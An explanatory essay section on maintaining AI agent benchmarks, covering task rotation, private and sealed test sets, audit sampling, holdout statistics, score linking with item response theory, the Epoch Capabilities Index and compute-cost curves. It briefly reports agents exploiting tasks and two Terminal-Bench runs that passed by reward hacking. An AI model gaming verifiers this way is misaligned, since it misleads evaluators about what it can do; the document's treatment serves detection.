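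A newer approach is to prepare a large stock of tasks and release them gradually. For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) collected 1,490 tasks from professional work in 55 fields, with help from more than 250 experts. Many began as projects that had taken the experts days or weeks. The team published 150 tasks, kept 1,017 private and still had 323 to check. It plans to periodically move private tasks into the public set and retire old public ones.

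If the organisers replaced all 150 public tasks twice a year, the private stock would last a little over three years without new contributions. Each replacement would give developers new tasks to study and let outsiders check them for faults.

The best agent in the paper, Codex with GPT-5.5, scored 82% on Terminal-Bench but less than 50% on the easiest tier of Agents' Last Exam and less than 10% on the hardest. Agents' Last Exam therefore had room for progress in mid-2026, but these scores don't show that rotation will preserve that room.

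Organisers who refresh a benchmark must also decide again what it should represent. Sun and colleagues chose fields from a US government classification of occupations. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call this a mistake for anyone tracking frontier models, because AI affects the economy so unevenly. Their rival benchmark has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design and cybersecurity. The disagreement is mostly about purpose, since a narrow selection may track the frontier better, while a broad one is more useful for judging how much ordinary work agents can do.

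### Private tasks and outside scrutiny

Keeping test tasks private makes it harder to train models on them, but an evaluator who runs a model through its developer's servers still sends the tasks to that developer. A contract can forbid the developer to keep or study them, though outsiders would have trouble checking that it complied.

Secrecy also makes faults harder to find. Independent readers discovered many of the bad tests in SWE-bench because they could inspect the tasks and run the code. Epoch AI now conducts outside reviews of benchmarks, and in October 2026 Mantell and Stewart reported that it had verified one, found three flawed, and lacked enough information to judge four others. Information can be missing for reasons other than secrecy, but a reviewer would face the same problem with a fully private benchmark.

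As a compromise, organisers can give an independent auditor access to all the private tasks and publish a random sample for everyone else. If the sample weren't random, they might publish only their best tasks. They can release the remaining tasks when they retire them, so the public can eventually examine those too.

### Sealed environments and realism

A sealed environment contains the software and files an agent needs but blocks access to places where it might find the answer. Agents' Last Exam lets the agent write only to an output folder and hides the folder that holds the reference answers. After repairing an exploited task, evaluators still need to test it with new attacks, because another route to the answer may remain.

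Sealing makes results easier to reproduce, because a live website can change between two runs. But a copied website has no redesigns, new pop-ups or outages, so an agent can score well without being able to cope with them. Copies can also add unrealistic obstacles. WebArena's version of Reddit limits how often an agent can post, and Kapoor and colleagues found that posting tasks were much more likely to fail when run one after another.

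For work that normally involves the web, evaluators can report scores both with and without web access, as Cursor did. The score without access is a cleaner estimate of what the agent can do unaided, while the score with access is closer to what a customer would get. A large difference between the two is a reason to read the transcripts of the runs with access.

### Auditing runs that passed

Sealing does not help if the verifier accepts bad work, so someone has to examine the passes. If a reviewer checks 60 randomly chosen passes and finds nothing wrong, the true rate of undeserved passes is probably below 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 passes with no errors found. At 15 minutes per pass, the two audits would take 15 and 75 hours.

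Reviewers can also check suspicious runs first, as long as they keep those runs separate from the random sample when estimating the rate. Dong and colleagues found two runs that passed Terminal-Bench tasks by reward hacking. Both stood out in measurements that pass/fail scoring discards. Recording those measurements took one or two extra lines of code per task.

### A product team with 200 tasks

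Suppose a product team has 200 test cases for its agent. Before tuning begins, the team randomly assigns 120 to a visible set for daily use and seals the other 80. It keeps cases from the same bug in the same set, because otherwise a fix for a visible case would also fix a near-copy in the sealed set.

If the agent passes about 85% of the tasks and nobody has overfitted, the standard error of the gap between the two scores is

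√(0.85 × 0.15 × (1/120 + 1/80)) ≈ 5.2 points.

The gap between the visible and sealed pass rates has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, or about 10 points, to be detectable at 95% confidence. If the agent passes 102 visible tasks (85%) and 62 sealed ones (77.5%), the team cannot tell whether the 7.5-point gap comes from overfitting or chance. Failing to detect a gap is also weak evidence against overfitting, since the test would detect a true gap of 5 points only about 16% of the time.

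| Visible tasks | Sealed tasks | Gap needed for an alarm (points) | True gap that triggers an alarm 80% of the time (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 20 | 16.5 | 23.6 |
| 150 | 50 | 11.4 | 16.3 |
| 120 | 80 | 10.1 | 14.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.9 | 14.1 |
| 120 | 400 | 7.3 | 10.4 |
| 400 | 400 | 4.9 | 7.1 |

With 200 tasks, an even split is hardly better than 120 and 80, so the team may as well keep the larger visible set. Sealing only 20 tasks would make the check almost useless. Adding sealed tasks helps, but with 120 visible tasks the threshold never falls below 6.4 points, because the visible score still varies by chance. To detect gaps of around 5 points, the team needs about 400 tasks in each set.

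The team can get more information from the same tasks by running an early version of the agent on both sets and later comparing how much each score has changed. This cancels out any initial difference in difficulty between the sets. If the verdict changes on one task in twenty between the two versions, the threshold is about 6.3 points; at one in ten, it is 8.9 points. The advantage disappears if the agent's verdicts often change by chance.

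Frequent checks cause two problems, the first of which is false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year at 5%, a simple correction raises the threshold from 10.1 points to 12.9 for quarterly checks and 14.8 for monthly ones. This correction is somewhat too strict, because repeated checks on the same tasks tend to give similar results.

The second is that the team may start using the sealed score to choose between versions. If 4 versions were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest of their scores on 80 tasks would be about 4 points too high. With 52 versions, one for each week of the year, it would be about 9 points too high. If the versions were nearly identical, the excess would be about a third as large.

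Checking quarterly or before each major release is therefore reasonable for a set of this size. Someone outside the engineering team should run the check and report only whether the gap exceeds the threshold, which limits feedback much as the Ladder does.

Engineers will eventually want to know why sealed tasks failed. Any task they study should move to the visible set, but moving only the failures would distort the sealed score. If the agent failed 12 of the 80 tasks and the team moved just those, the agent would score 100% on the remaining 68. It is better to open a random 20 each quarter and seal 20 new ones, which requires 80 new cases a year. The visible set should get recent cases at the same time, because otherwise a gap between the two scores might only mean that customers' requests had changed.

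Holding out a random set of test cases detects tuning to particular cases. By Kapoor and colleagues' standard, a team that claims its agent can handle new kinds of requests should also hold out whole categories of requests.

### Keeping versions comparable

Replacing a benchmark's tasks means new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Organisers can still relate the two sets of scores by keeping some tasks in both versions, or by running some of the same agents on both.

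Item response theory, which testing agencies developed to compare students who had taken different exams, provides the mathematics. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, which *Messier* (2026) applies to individual agent tasks:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

Here *P* is the probability that a system passes a task, θ is the system's ability and β is the task's difficulty. When θ equals β, the system has an even chance of passing. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of passing any task by about 2.7. A computer estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of passes and failures.

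A two-parameter version also gives each task a "discrimination", which is how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) adds a floor for guessing, so that even a very weak model has a 25% chance of answering a four-option question correctly.

Suppose all tasks in each version are equally difficult, and a linking agent passes 80% of the old version and 50% of the new one. Its odds of passing a task have fallen from 4:1 to 1:1, a factor of four. Another agent passed 70% of the old version, so its odds were 2.33:1. Dividing by four gives 0.58:1, or an expected score of about 37% on the new version. The organisers can estimate this without running the second agent on the new version.

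The method needs few reruns. Dong and colleagues split ALE-Bench, the set of programming contests, into an old half and a harder new half. Linking the halves by rerunning only three reference agents came within 1 to 3 points of the accuracy they got by rerunning every old model. They also recommend fixing each task's baseline and expert solution and recording the date. When hardware changes, organisers can remeasure both solutions on the new machine and score agents relative to them.

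Shared tasks can leak, however. If new models have memorised these anchor tasks but not the rest, their ability looks too high and the new tasks look too hard. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which tracks the price of AI services at constant quality, therefore tests its ten anchor benchmarks before relying on them. It also recalculates the scale with a different set of anchors to check for contamination. An agent benchmark could do the same with two groups of anchor tasks, keeping one private.

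Linking also fails when there is too little overlap. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that 11 of the 13 scaffolds on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had run on only one benchmark. A low score for such a scaffold could mean that it is weak or that its benchmark is hard. Running a few common scaffolds on every benchmark would help tell these explanations apart.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

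The best-known working example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from scores on 41 benchmarks. Two models that have never taken the same test can still be compared through other models that took both tests. Epoch AI models the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. The scale has two fixed points: Claude 3.5 Sonnet is always 130 and GPT-5 is always 150.

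The steeper a benchmark's slope, the faster it will wear out. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose ability is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML remains useful over a wider range of ability.

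In November 2026, Stewart and colleagues reported a record index score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra. The slopes above give expected scores of about 91% and 87% on WeirdML. On ARC-AGI, both models should score over 99%, less than half a point apart. Hong later listed Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the index.

The November update also introduced a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model and the probability that one model is better than another. It estimated a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance that it was more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. These probabilities are more informative than a ranking, which would put Astra ahead in both cases without showing that the first comparison is less certain.

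Index scores from different months need to be compared with care. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Astra had 166 points, three fewer than in November. Because the index estimates every model and benchmark together, new results or a new method can change a model's score after its release. The index's switch to a Bayesian method changed scores by only about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

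The index's formula gives expected scores that approach 100% but never reach it, so Epoch AI counts perfect scores as 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticises the index's dependence on such choices. The choice could matter because, on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, an expected score of 99.9% implies a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% implies only 22. A model's other results limit the effect, and Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. As models improve, Epoch AI will need a steady supply of harder benchmarks to keep to that rule.

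A single number also hides differences between fields. Lee reported that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Someone choosing an agent for a particular job therefore still needs a test of that job. Fithian also notes that combining many benchmarks makes the index harder to interpret than a time horizon, which at least refers to hours of human work.

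An index can also be useful within a single benchmark. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) adapts Epoch AI's method to put agents and computer-science research tasks on one scale, using both whether a run beat the human reference and by how much. The resulting ranking of agents is almost the same as ranking them by pass rate. The main gain is therefore an estimate of each task's difficulty, which helps organisers choose anchors for the next version.

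### Scores as curves over compute

An agent's score also depends on how much computation it is allowed to use. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming. It solved almost no problems on the first try, but over 15% with 1,000 tries at each and over 30% with a million. On HumanEval, they found that retrying GPT-4 with slightly more random output did about as well as the most elaborate agents, one of which, LATS, cost over 50 times more.

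A leaderboard that ignores cost can therefore rank systems higher for spending more. The UK's AI Security Institute addressed this in its 2026 work by treating scores as curves over compute. The invented example below shows how much information can be lost by reporting only one point on the curve.

| Budget per task | Agent A (%) | Agent B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40 | 30 |
| $10 | 50 | 50 |
| $100 | 55 | 70 |

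The whole curve shows that agent A is better for cheap, routine work and agent B is better for problems worth spending more on. They tie at $10, so testing only at that budget could suggest that the benchmark can no longer separate them. For a test of dangerous abilities, the high-budget end of the curve matters most if a determined attacker could afford it.

Evaluators don't always need a separate run for each budget. If the agent doesn't know its budget and the harness records its work throughout, one long run shows what the agent would have achieved on a smaller budget. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing token counts as well as dollar costs, so that readers can recalculate the curve of score against cost when prices change. These curves don't help with saturation when every agent passes nearly every task even on a small budget.

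### Deciding in advance when to retire a benchmark

Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks usually take one to three years to saturate, so organisers should set rules for retiring a benchmark when they release it. If the decision is left until later, the people making it may have a stake in the outcome, since developers have a reason to keep a saturated test that their model leads and to look for faults in one where it has fallen behind. Nobody seems to have tested whether setting rules in advance leads to better decisions, but it would at least make it obvious when someone departs from them.

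The rules should say which use of the score has to stop. The thresholds here are examples:

| Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The top ten form a single tier in two reviews six months apart | Stop ranking the leaders by score |
| A random audit of 100 passes finds more than 10 undeserved | Suspend claims about ability until the verifier is repaired |
| The visible score exceeds the sealed score by more than the threshold, and does so again on new tasks | Stop using the visible score as an estimate of ability |
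| More than half of the tasks that leading systems fail turn out to be faulty | Stop using the benchmark to measure further progress |

Organisers can also retire tasks one at a time. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* counts a question as saturated once three chosen models have all answered it correctly. Removing such questions makes a test cheaper to run but lowers every model's percentage score, so old and new scores must be put on a common scale before they are compared. Organisers should keep a few easy tasks to check for regressions.

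Retired tasks can still serve as a regression suite or as a check that a cheap model meets a minimum standard. If the tasks were private, the organisers can publish them along with the old runs. Outsiders can then check how many of the passes were deserved, and the next benchmark's makers can avoid the same mistakes.
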